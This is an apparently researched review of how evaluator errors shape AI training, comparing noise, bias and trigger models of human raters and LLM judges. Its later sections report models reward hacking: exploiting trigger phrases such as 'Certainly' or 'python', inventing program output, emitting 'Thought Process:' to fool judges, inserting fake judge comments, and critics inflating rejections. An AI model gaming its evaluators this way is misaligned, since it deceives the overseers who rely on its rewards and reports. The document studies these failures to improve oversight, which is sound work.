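The two judges would have the same error rates and detection margin when tested on outputs from before training. Suppose a developer then trains a model with a reward of 1 for each acceptance and a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the model follows the logit rule with its earlier behaviour as the default, and λ is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. At λ = 50, the model works honestly almost all the time with the first judge, but with the second, about 96% of its outputs are shortcuts that contain the phrase.

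These numbers are invented. An average error rate is the wrong summary once the model changes what it produces, as with the convincing explanations in the verdict game. The size of that change depends on the strength of training. At λ = 20, the phrase appears in only 6% of outputs, because the penalty still limits the change.

A model can trigger a rater's errors even when they don't come from bias. The rater for whom attention takes effort makes no avoidable mistakes, and at λs = 4 passes 7% of bad outputs when 20% of outputs are bad. If the model learns to write in a way that doubles that effort, for instance by burying the important steps in technical detail, λs falls to 2 and the rater passes 53% of the bad outputs.

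Conversely, a model may be unable to exploit a strong bias. For example, some judges favour the first of two answers. If the developer randomises the order, this bias still causes many wrong verdicts, but the model cannot learn to put its answer first.

The trigger view can be too pessimistic. Almost any evaluator will accept some bad output, but if a model produces the necessary phrase only once in a trillion attempts, training may never find it. Errors that a model cannot trigger also matter, because they lower the detection margin and can make honest work not worth the effort. An average error rate is still useful for grading a finished model, as long as the model does not adapt to the grader and the test resembles its real outputs.

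### Where the views disagree

The three views differ on how raising the stakes for the evaluator affects errors. On the noise view, errors should shrink whenever all the evaluator's payoffs grow, by an amount that can be calculated from the plain logit rule. On the bias view, the effect should be smaller or absent, except where random mistakes were part of the problem. A change in relative payoffs, such as a bigger bonus for catching shortcuts with no change in the cost of checking, does not distinguish these two views, since a rater with noisy beliefs would also check more. The trigger view makes no general prediction. Higher pay would help only if it removed the particular errors that the model exploits, and it would have no effect on a checking program, which has nothing at stake.

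The three views also differ on whether a model can learn to cause errors. If λ is fixed and only quality affects the verdict, two equally bad outputs have the same chance of acceptance, so under the noise view a model can make a bad output more likely to be accepted only by improving it. This prediction is weaker if attention takes effort, because some outputs are harder to check than others. The bias view predicts that trained models will drift towards whatever evaluators already overrate, such as confidence. The trigger view predicts the same drift towards any fault within the model's reach, including faults that psychologists would not think of. During training, the false-accept rate on the model's own outputs should then rise, even if the rate on a fixed set of test outputs stays the same.

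The last disagreement is about whether the evaluator and the model adjust to each other until neither has a reason to change. In a quantal response equilibrium, each responds to what the other actually does, so more shortcuts should lead to more checking, and the probabilities of the two should be consistent with each other once both sides settle. On the bias view, behaviour can settle while beliefs remain wrong, and raters who underestimate a model may keep skimming after it has learned to take shortcuts. On the trigger view, most of the adjustment should come from the model. A judge whose weights stay fixed during training cannot respond, so the model can keep exploiting an error until the developer notices and changes the judge.

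## Do errors shrink when more is at stake?

Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. If the rater is 60% sure that an output is bad, rejecting it is worth 6 cents on average and accepting it is worth 4. If the rater is 80% sure, the values are 8 and 2 cents. If the rater is 60% sure but earns $1, the values are 60 and 40 cents. The table shows how often the rater would pick the verdict with the lower value under the logit rule and under Luce's ratio rule. The logit rule uses a precision of 0.5 for payoffs in cents.

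| | Logit rule | Luce's ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| **60% sure, 10 cents** | 27% | 40% |
| **80% sure, 10 cents** | 5% | 20% |
| **60% sure, $1** | almost 0% | 40% |

Both rules predict more mistakes in close calls, but only the logit rule predicts fewer mistakes when every payoff grows tenfold. Much of the evidence for quantal response equilibrium, including the own-payoff effect, comes from experiments that changed one payoff relative to the others, so it can't show whether mistakes become rarer when all the payoffs grow together.

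A rater who always picked the verdict that seemed more likely to be right would still be wrong 40% of the time when only 60% sure. Higher pay can reduce those errors only if it makes the rater look more closely.

### Close calls in the laboratory

People make more mistakes when their options are close in value, but the logit formula gets the details wrong. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had 100 people in Vienna each play 200 games of matching pennies. In every game, one of each player's payoffs was between €10 and €48, while the others stayed at €8 or €16. Each person received the earnings from one randomly chosen game.

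The study tested whether a single distribution of errors could explain each person's choices across all the games. It rejected quantal response for 70% of participants when it assumed logit errors and took the payoffs at face value. It rejected quantal response for only 30% when it allowed any shape of error and any utility function that increases with money. Some of those rejections are probably false, because the test rejects too often with only 200 choices per person.

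For the group as a whole, the test rejected every version of the theory. The versions with a flexible error distribution were still good approximations, achieving more than 90% of the maximum possible improvement over random guessing on these data.

The estimated errors differed from logit errors in two ways that matter for raters. Very small and very large errors were more common than the logit rule implies, and moderate ones were rarer. If some large errors come from lapses of attention, they could persist even when the right choice is obvious and valuable. People also overvalued the action at the top of the screen by about €3. The plain logit rule does not include such a preference, but a default can represent it.

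Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, used a test that requires no assumption about the shape of the errors. Suppose the expected payoff of action j changes from u_j to u′_j between two games, and its probability changes from p_j to p′_j. If the errors have the same distribution in both games, then

Σ (u′_j − u_j)(p′_j − p_j) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all the actions. On balance, probability has to move towards the actions whose payoffs improved most. The full test applies similar conditions to longer chains of games.

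The players were 96 students in California, who chose among three cards in four versions of a matching game. The versions differed only in Row's payoffs. In one version, Row earned 20 points instead of 10 when both players chose card 1, and the share of Row players choosing that card rose from 27% to 47%. Column players, who won when both chose card 1, also chose it more often, up from 33% to 49%. Column's shift made card 2 the best choice for Row, with an expected payoff of 19.7 points, against 17.8 for card 1 and 17.3 for the third card. But Row players chose card 2 only 22% of the time, less often than either other card.

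With these average choice rates, the sum above is about −0.09, so this pair of games breaks the condition. Row players followed the payoff that had changed and allowed too little for Column's reaction. Their mistake of choosing card 1 instead of card 2 cost less than 2 cents on average, with each point worth 0.9 cents. But a quantal response player who knew how Column was playing would still have chosen card 2 most often.

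Melo and colleagues rejected quantal response equilibrium for the pooled data, and all the violations came from Row players. When they tested each of the 96 students separately, they rejected it at the 5% level for only 29. The other 67 results are weak evidence for the theory, because the students played each version for only 10 or 20 rounds, which leaves little chance of detecting a violation.

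Both tests assume that a player's errors keep the same distribution when payoffs change. A rejection could therefore mean that errors grow with payoffs, rather than that people respond to something other than expected payoffs. Testing the effect of payoff size requires an experiment that multiplies all payoffs by the same factor.

### Multiplying every payoff

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested the logit prediction that errors shrink as payoffs grow in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity*, using games similar to matching pennies. They found little support for it, but the theory fitted significantly better once they allowed players to differ in precision.

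Differences in precision between players can hide part of the effect of higher stakes. Suppose the better action earns 1 point more than the worse one, and half the players have a precision of 0.2 and half a precision of 4. The first half choose correctly 55% of the time and the second half 98%, for an average of 77%. If everyone had the same precision and averaged 77%, doubling the payoffs would raise accuracy to 91%. In the mixed group it rises only to 80%, because the precise players already make very few errors and the imprecise ones barely react. With a tenfold increase, though, the mixed group would reach 94%, so differences in precision can't hide an effect of that size.

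*Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* (2018) reports an experiment in which 94 people at the University of Leicester each made one choice in each of 12 games with three or four actions. A random half could earn up to £5 and earned £3.44 on average, while the rest could earn up to £25 and earned £17.45 on average. The pattern of choices did not differ significantly between the groups in any game, and both groups gave nearly the same reasons for their choices.

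With about 47 people in each group, a difference of less than 20 percentage points in one game would usually not be significant, so small effects could easily have been missed. But the logit rule often predicts large ones. If 60% of people choose the better of two actions at the lower stakes, and their beliefs about the other player stay the same, 88% should choose it when the payoffs are five times as large. If shifts that large had occurred in many of the 12 games, the comparison would probably have shown at least one.

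The Leicester paper cites a review by Camerer and Hogarth of 74 experiments, most of which found that higher pay had no effect on average performance. Where pay did have an effect, it most often reduced the spread of people's responses. This also gives some support to the noise view, since fewer random mistakes would reduce the spread.

Whether pay depends on performance may matter more than the amount. Libby and Lipe found that people spent 21% more time on accounting judgements when part of their pay depended on how well they did. But Moffatt estimated from choices between gambles that doubling the payoffs would lengthen decision times by less than 3%, while doubling the complexity would lengthen them by almost 40%. If raters behave similarly, a developer might gain more from making outputs easier to judge than from raising an existing bonus.

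Even introducing performance pay may not reduce errors. Most of the recent comparisons of paid and unpaid individual decisions found no significant difference. Gneezy and Rustichini found that people who expected no reward for answering test questions did better than some of those who were paid per answer, perhaps because payment reduced interest in the task.

### Language models and the size of the prize

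In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave language models the version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt had used with people. Every payoff was a multiple of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000. Row's prize for Top–Left was two, four or eight times the base prize, and most of the other payoffs followed the original game. The prompt described a single, simultaneous choice against "another participant" and did not mention equilibrium or randomising.

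Six models played both roles, with each decision in a new conversation. Three were open-weight models that Foster ran on local hardware, and three were commercial. In each condition, each open-weight model made 8,640 decisions and each commercial model made 2,160. The table shows the results for a Top–Left prize of eight times the base, when the models reasoned before answering. In the last two columns, they could also request random numbers.

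| | Row plays Top | Column plays Left | Top, with random numbers | Left, with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| **People (Goeree and Holt)** | 96% | 16% | – | – |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 95% | 17% | 55% | 11% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 98% | 23% | 58% | 16% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 99% | 0% | 78% | 0.3% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 99.7% | 15% | 99% | 9% |
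| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 99% | 2% | 74% | 9% |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 97% | 47% | 53% | 31% |

Without random numbers, every model showed the own-payoff effect about as strongly as people did, and Haiku's rates nearly matched the human rates. Part of the resemblance could come from the published literature. Goeree's or Holt's name appeared in 13% of the Gemini replies that Foster searched and in hardly any of the other models' replies.

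The size of the prize made little difference. Raising the base prize tenfold changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points in either role. If both players had a precision of 1 per base prize at $10, quantal response equilibrium would predict that Row plays Top 84% of the time at $10, 60% at $100 and 51% at $1,000. It would predict that Column plays Left 33.5%, 13% and 12.5% of the time at those prizes.

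Many of the observed shares were already close to 0% or 100%, so they had little room to move in one direction. Qwen3.8's answers without reasoning are a better test. At $100, with the Top–Left prize at eight times the base, it chose Top 67% of the time. If its beliefs about the opponent stayed the same, the logit rule would predict 52% at $10 and 99.9% at $1,000, an average of 76%. The actual average over those two prizes, calculated from Foster's figures, was 64%.

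Some results changed with the prize, but not steadily. Luna, playing Column after reasoning, chose Left 17.5% of the time at $10, 32.5% at $100 and 19.2% at $1,000. Gemma 4 showed a similar rise and fall when it answered immediately. Foster concludes that the amount affects choices the way wording does, not as an incentive.

The prizes offered to the models were hypothetical. Foster cites an experiment by Holt and Laury in which larger real payoffs made people more cautious about risk, while larger hypothetical payoffs did not. Foster's results therefore show that a bigger number in the prompt doesn't make these models more precise, but not what a model would do if it had something to gain.

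### Percentages that do not come from randomness

Foster presented each game in 12 ways, changing the order of the actions and the letters that stood for them. This showed that many intermediate percentages did not come from random choice. At a base prize of $100 and a Top–Left prize of $400, Gemma 4 chose Top in 50% of its immediate answers. It chose Top in all 240 replies when Top was listed first, and in none of the 240 when Top was listed second.

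Nemotron's 47% for Left in the table has the same cause, since it chose the first option in 95.5% of its replies as Column. When it answered without reasoning, letters mattered more, and it was 48 percentage points more likely to choose an action labeled Z than one labeled W.

When the models reasoned, the order of the options mattered most where the payoffs favoured neither action. With a Top–Left prize of twice the base, Row had no reason to prefer Top or Bottom, and Gemma 4 chose the first option in all 1,440 replies. For 65 of the 72 prompt versions with the larger prizes, it chose Top in all 40 replies. This fits the claim that mistakes cluster in close calls, but the order of the options makes these mistakes predictable. A developer who repeated a close comparison in the same order would mostly get the same verdict from such a judge, and could mistake the agreement for confidence.

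Foster also read a sample of 68 replies. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku often worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, "But since I have to pick one", it chose Top. As Column, Haiku sometimes chose Right because it had the higher equilibrium probability and sometimes chose Left because the two players' joint earnings were higher, so its 17%, which looks similar to the human figure, combines choices made for two different reasons.

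The models also failed to randomise when the prompt told them what probabilities to use. Foster asked for one letter with a stated probability and another otherwise, with no opponent and no prize. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter. Seeing their own earlier choices led most models to alternate or fill quotas. With access to random numbers, all six came close to the required probabilities. A developer who wants a judge to examine a random third of outputs more closely should therefore draw the random numbers outside the model.

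In the game itself, access to random numbers helped only when a model chose to use them. Haiku did so in almost every decision and came close to the Nash equilibrium. With the larger prizes, Gemma 4 requested a number only 7% of the time and kept choosing Top.

### What a fitted λ measures

The logit rule has fitted language models' choices well in experiments that varied how much better one action was than another without changing the overall scale of the payoffs. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) tested four open-weight models on all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. For each game, they identified an action that game theory recommends and calculated how much more it would earn than the alternative against an opponent who chose at random.

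In three of the models, choices followed the payoff difference between the actions with a precision of about 1.9 to 2.0. At a precision of 2, the better action has a 73% chance of being chosen when its advantage is half a point and an 88% chance when it is 1 point. When the payoffs were equal, these models chose each action about equally often. Their choices depended on the payoff difference about twice as strongly as people's did. But the payoffs always ran from 1 to 4, so the results do not show how the models would choose if payoffs ran from 10 to 40.

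A higher λ did not mean better play in this experiment. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, chose the recommended action more often than the other three, but its fitted λ was lower than theirs and similar to the human one. The calculation of λ assumes that the opponent chooses at random, and GPT-OSS often chose as if it expected the opponent to respond to the payoffs. Similarly, a judge that takes account of how a model will try to fool it could look imprecise to a researcher who leaves that out of the calculation.

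Two models can also have nearly the same λ for different reasons. Ferraz and colleagues compared a base version of Qwen2.5 with a version trained further to follow instructions. The two made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases. The researchers could read the payoff advantage from the internal activity of both, but variations in that internal signal predicted the choice beyond what the payoffs predicted only in the further-trained version. When they artificially strengthened the signal in games with an obviously better action, both versions shifted towards that action, but the further-trained one shifted about four times as much. If the link between payoffs and choices differs inside the two models, they may not have similar λ on new games.

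Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, warn against treating λ as a measure of rationality. Multiplying λ by the average range of payoffs makes it independent of the payoff unit, but the result still depends on the payoffs the researcher assumes. Their own estimates for a bluffing game used a payoff formula that came from an earlier draft and did not match the game the models had played.

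In that game, each player received a private number from 1 to 6, claimed a number at least as high, and decided which of the opponent's claims to challenge. Bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73% across models. A single bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium the researchers tried, including the quantal response versions. The wording of the game could change how often a model bluffed far more than any estimate of precision would suggest. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the game differently, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

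The audit also found errors in how the first version of the study recorded choices. A limit on reply length caused some models to return empty answers, and the software replaced these with fixed moves, which readers would have taken for the models' strategies. Similarly, a judge whose cut-off replies are counted as "accept" would appear lenient by default.

### Can temperature stand for noise?

Language models have a setting, the sampling temperature, that closely resembles 1/λ. A model assigns each possible next word or symbol a score, z, and selects it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the scores for two verdicts differ by α times the difference in their expected payoffs, the model follows the logit rule with λ = α/T, so doubling the temperature halves λ.

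Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, tested the connection with GPT-4o-mini. The model had to infer from a ball's colour which of two boxes it came from, in 400 situations with different odds. For each situation, the probability that a given box was correct was known. The researchers repeated each situation 20 times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and fitted a logit curve to the model's choices.

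The fitted λ was effectively infinite at a temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. Doubling the temperature from 0.5 to 1 reduced λ by about a third rather than half. One possible reason is that the scores were not exactly proportional to expected payoffs. If the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, temperature would have affected that text as well as the answer.

These results again concern close calls, because a right answer always earned 1 point and a wrong one always lost 1. Huang and colleagues also added a mirror image of every observation, with the boxes swapped. This forces the curve to pass through 50% when the odds are even, so the fit could not detect a preference for one box. Foster's results suggest that such preferences can be large.

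With preferences of this kind, doubling the temperature no longer has the same effect as halving the stakes. Suppose a judge's score for rejecting a bad output is 1 point higher than its score for accepting it, with a habit of accepting contributing −2 to the difference and the payoffs contributing 3. At a temperature of 1, the judge rejects the output 73% of the time. Doubling the temperature halves both parts, so the difference falls to 0.5 and the judge rejects the output 62% of the time. Halving the stakes halves only the payoff part, so the difference becomes −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and the judge rejects the output 38% of the time.

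Temperature can stand for 1/λ when a model answers immediately, has no default, and assigns scores in proportion to payoffs. Changing it doesn't test whether stakes matter, because the developer chooses the temperature regardless of what the verdict is worth. It is still unclear whether higher stakes change the scores. In Foster's tests of immediate answers, higher temperatures made choices less regular and moved them towards 50%, even where that took them further from the equilibrium. Gemma 4 still preferred the first option, choosing it 79% of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 78% at 1.5.

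A higher temperature can still be useful if a developer combines several answers. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A single answer was most accurate at a temperature of 0, but a vote among three or five answers was more accurate at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0 the answers mostly agree, so extra votes add little.

### An experiment with real raters and judges

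The people in these experiments were playing games or making decisions for themselves, not grading AI outputs. Paying raters more for correct verdicts would not be enough to test the model, because raters with noisy beliefs would also check more. The test also has to raise the cost of checking by the same factor.

One way is to sell the check. Raters would decide whether to accept programs written by a model. They would earn 40 cents for each right verdict and could pay 10 cents per program to see the results of a reliable hidden test. The experimenter would tell raters that 30% of the programs were bad in one condition and 20% in the other. For a rater who would accept the program without the test, buying the test is worth 2 cents more than not buying it in the first condition and 2 cents less in the second. For other raters, the reward and the price would both be five times as large. The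 table gives the logit prediction for an invented precision of 0.2, with payoffs in cents and no default.

| | Pays 40 cents, test costs 10 cents | Pays $2, test costs 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **30% of programs are bad** | 60% buy the test | 88% buy the test |
| **20% of programs are bad** | 40% buy the test | 12% buy the test |

If errors grow in proportion to payoffs, the two columns should be the same. If higher pay only makes people more conscientious, purchases should rise in both rows. Under the logit rule, purchases should rise in the first row and fall in the second. A default would change the percentages but not these directions. Larger real stakes may also make people more cautious about risk, and therefore more willing to buy the test, so the predicted fall in the second row is more informative than the predicted rise in the first.

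About 35 independent decisions in each condition would be enough to detect changes this large, but detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take roughly 350. Repeated decisions by the same rater are not independent, so the experiment would need many raters. In a version where raters cannot buy the test, the experimenter could also vary how obvious the faults are, to find out whether higher pay reduces mistakes in close calls or only in easy cases.

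For a language-model judge, the prompt could state the verdict's consequences, for example that accepting a program will release it to ten users, a thousand or a million. Foster's results suggest using many numbers and looking for a steady trend, since a particular number may have its own effect. The experimenter should also vary the order of the verdicts and include a version in which the same number appears as a meaningless reference code.

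False accepts and false rejects both need measuring, because a warning about consequences may only make the judge stricter. The judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a detection margin of 0.50. Under the logit rule with a default, doubling its stakes would lower its false-accept rate to about 14% and raise its margin to 0.80. If the judge instead became stricter, and its odds of rejecting any answer were multiplied by 2.7, it would accept 16% of wrong answers and reject 34% of correct ones. Its margin would stay at 0.50, but a developer who counted only false accepts could hardly tell this case from the first.

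Training can change the reward a judge receives for a right verdict, whereas a prompt can only describe the stakes. A developer could train two copies of a judge on the same labelled outputs, with the same penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, and give one copy ten times the reward. In the formula with a default, this is equivalent to multiplying λ by ten. Some training methods rescale rewards to a standard size, which would cancel the difference, so the developer would need one that doesn't. Any gain would be limited to outputs whose faults the judge can recognise.

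## Can a model learn to trigger the errors?

Standard quantal response equilibrium treats each of the evaluator's errors as an independent draw, so a model that gets one bad answer accepted learns nothing it can use again. But if the evaluator accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, the model can learn to use that phrase every time.

Training searches for whatever the evaluator rewards. In the most common methods, the model writes several answers to each question, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If an answer scored well because of a phrase, that phrase becomes more likely too.

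*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and not otherwise on the question or the text of the answer. That probability stays the same throughout training. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or the answer, and its rate can change as the model learns. A triggerable error is a systematic one whose feature the model can learn to produce.

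### How random errors scale the training signal

Let α be the false-accept rate and β the false-reject rate, so that the detection margin J is 1 − α − β. A good answer earns 1 − β on average and a bad one earns α. If a share x of the model's answers are bad, the average reward is

(1 − x)(1 − β) + xα = 1 − β − xJ

A good answer therefore scores xJ above the average, and a bad one scores (1 − x)J below it. With a perfect evaluator these gaps would be x and 1 − x, so random errors multiply the whole training signal by J.

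Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for how the share of bad answers to a question changes during training. In its simplest form it is

dx/dt = −η (J/σ) x²(1 − x)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which the training algorithm divides them. Bad answers die out if J is above zero and take over if J is below zero. At exactly zero, the model drifts. Nothing changes when x is exactly 0 or 1, because training can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. The same limit applies to tricks.

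To test the theory, researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| False accepts | False rejects | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
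| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J in every row. The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training whenever J is positive, but these runs were too short to confirm that.

With J at 0.3, false accepts did more damage than false rejects, and the equation may explain why. On a question that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.44 with false accepts and 0.19 with false rejects, so learning should start more than twice as fast with false rejects.

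Many developers also penalise the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. The optimum is then a logit rule, as derived earlier, and the odds of a bad answer are its original odds multiplied by exp(−λJ). So random evaluator errors have the same effect as making the model less precise. If half the answers are bad before training and λ is 4, a perfect evaluator (J = 1) reduces the share to 2%, while one with a J of 0.5 reduces it only to 12%. Longer training doesn't close this gap. Rad and colleagues find a similar balance when the algorithm also divides rewards by σ.

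### How much noise models tolerate

Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random 40% of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Although this left a J of only 0.2, a Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which brings J to zero.

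In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found similar tolerance in programming. Their Qwen model scored within 1 point of clean training when they reversed up to 20% of the groups of answers, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% and above, it did much worse. The uncertainty range at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they don't claim a safe threshold.

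Lv and colleagues expected errors in grading single answers, rather than whole groups of answers, to make little difference. But when Plesner and colleagues applied 10% noise, reversing the grades of single answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing the grades of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. One likely reason is that if all the answers to a question are right, reversing the whole group's grades leaves them tied, so the model learns nothing, whereas reversing one answer's grade teaches the model to avoid a good solution.

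J does not explain every result. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv's experiment when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues note that this model reasoned poorly even with clean rewards.

The reward may also have contributed less to the successes than it seems. Lv and colleagues trained their Qwen model again with a reward for phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers. It reached 70.2%, then declined because it began to re-examine its reasoning until it ran out of space. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in *Spurious Rewards* (2026), where completely random rewards raised a related model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and some suspect that the model had seen the test questions before.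 If Qwen models can improve on this test with hardly any information about which answers are right, their tolerance of noise there is weak evidence for the theory.

Wrong answer keys are harder to classify because a model can trigger the error by giving the expected wrong answer, but that answer differs from question to question, so learning it doesn't provide a trick that works on every question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the correct answers with a model's own mistakes. With every answer key wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than after clean training, and no better than after rewarding the format alone. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's most common wrong answer as the answer key. Qwen models still did well on new questions, but Llama models did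 worse on them despite earning high rewards in training.

### Errors with a trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested tricks that work everywhere. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. Both started at about 20% accuracy. The researchers built errors into an otherwise perfect checker.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
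| **None** | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| **Accepts half of wrong answers at random** | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| **Accepts anything containing "Certainly"** | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| **Accepts anything containing "python"** | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both words earned full reward every time, but they led to different habits. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Their accuracy stopped improving because right and wrong answers now earned the same reward. With "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output without running it. Rewarding "python" therefore also rewarded a method that almost always gives the wrong answer.

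The researchers measured each phrase's "conditional advantage" to predict which triggers do the most damage. This is the average true score of the answers that contain the phrase, relative to the other answers to the same question and in units of their standard deviation. A negative value means answers with the phrase tend to be worse. The researchers then did a separate training run for each of about 60 three-word trigger phrases. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

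| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A rare phrase that appears in bad answers tends to disappear, because the checker still rewards correct answers without it, and training on those makes the phrase rarer. A common phrase can spread before that happens. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering the question.

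The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. In one comparison, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. When it instead accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer, its initial false-accept rate was lower, but the model did worse, probably because it learned to aim too high or too low.

False rejects did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, nearly all correct answers earned no reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

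### A trigger that worked half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen got worse at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as fast as with a perfect checker.

Comparing the payoffs can explain this. An answer with made-up program output is almost always wrong, so it earns reward only when the trigger works. Its expected payoff is therefore 1, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on how often the trigger works. Honest arithmetic earns about 0.2 at the start and about 0.9 after successful training, so at first even the trigger that works half the time earns more. But the model rarely uses that trigger at this stage, and honest arithmetic earns more once its accuracy passes 50%.

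The 80% trigger keeps its advantage for longer, which fits Qwen's early decline and later recovery. The fully reliable trigger always has a higher payoff than honest work, and a model that switches to it stops practising arithmetic, so the gap in payoffs stays wide.

By the same reasoning, a trigger that works half the time would be dangerous on tasks that a model can solve honestly only 10% of the time. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that models able to alter the program that checks them succeed at cheating most readily when honest reward is scarce.

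### Judges and tests that nobody sabotaged

Judges without planted errors can have triggers too. Gupta and Joshi cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which found that some judges approved an answer consisting only of a colon. Such symbols and stock openings like "Thought Process:" raised the false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, an older open-weight model, and to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run against a susceptible judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

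Whether a model finds such a trigger can depend on chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, another study in the survey, the same training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model began submitting empty answers. Training the judge on known tricks prevented these collapses, but a new search still found short phrases that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Some natural errors do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the tests that come with a widely used set of programming problems. These tests accept some programs that more thorough tests reject. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaks inflated the model's training reward by 8 points but did not affect its accuracy on new problems, and that the leaks did not grow over 800 steps of training. A likely reason is that each leak is specific to one problem, so a missing test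 for negative numbers in one exercise doesn't help a model with the next.

A model may never learn to exploit a judge's bias, even a general one. When researchers planted eight biases in judges that scored answers against lists of criteria, models began to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Developers can look for the dangerous errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends automated searches for faults, such as a checker taking the first number in a response as the answer.

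### Training the model against a critic

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried giving the model an opponent. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge had no access to the correct answers, and its weights stayed fixed. It judged each solution eight separate times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts.

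Despite the averaging, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began inserting fake comments from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

In the alternative version, the same model also played a critic that read each solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critique before deciding. If the solution received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic gained whenever it exposed an error that the judge would have missed.

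| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 72.6% |
| **Judge with a critic** | 74.7% |
| **Correct answers** | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more in practice because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

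The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments, the judge accepted them, and accuracy collapsed. So the critic had found its own way to trigger false rejections of good solutions. Even with the limit, it used bold text and objected to ambiguities in the wording of the problems. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because its reward still came only from rejections. The limit also keeps the critic from fully explaining some real mistakes, which take more than 150 words.

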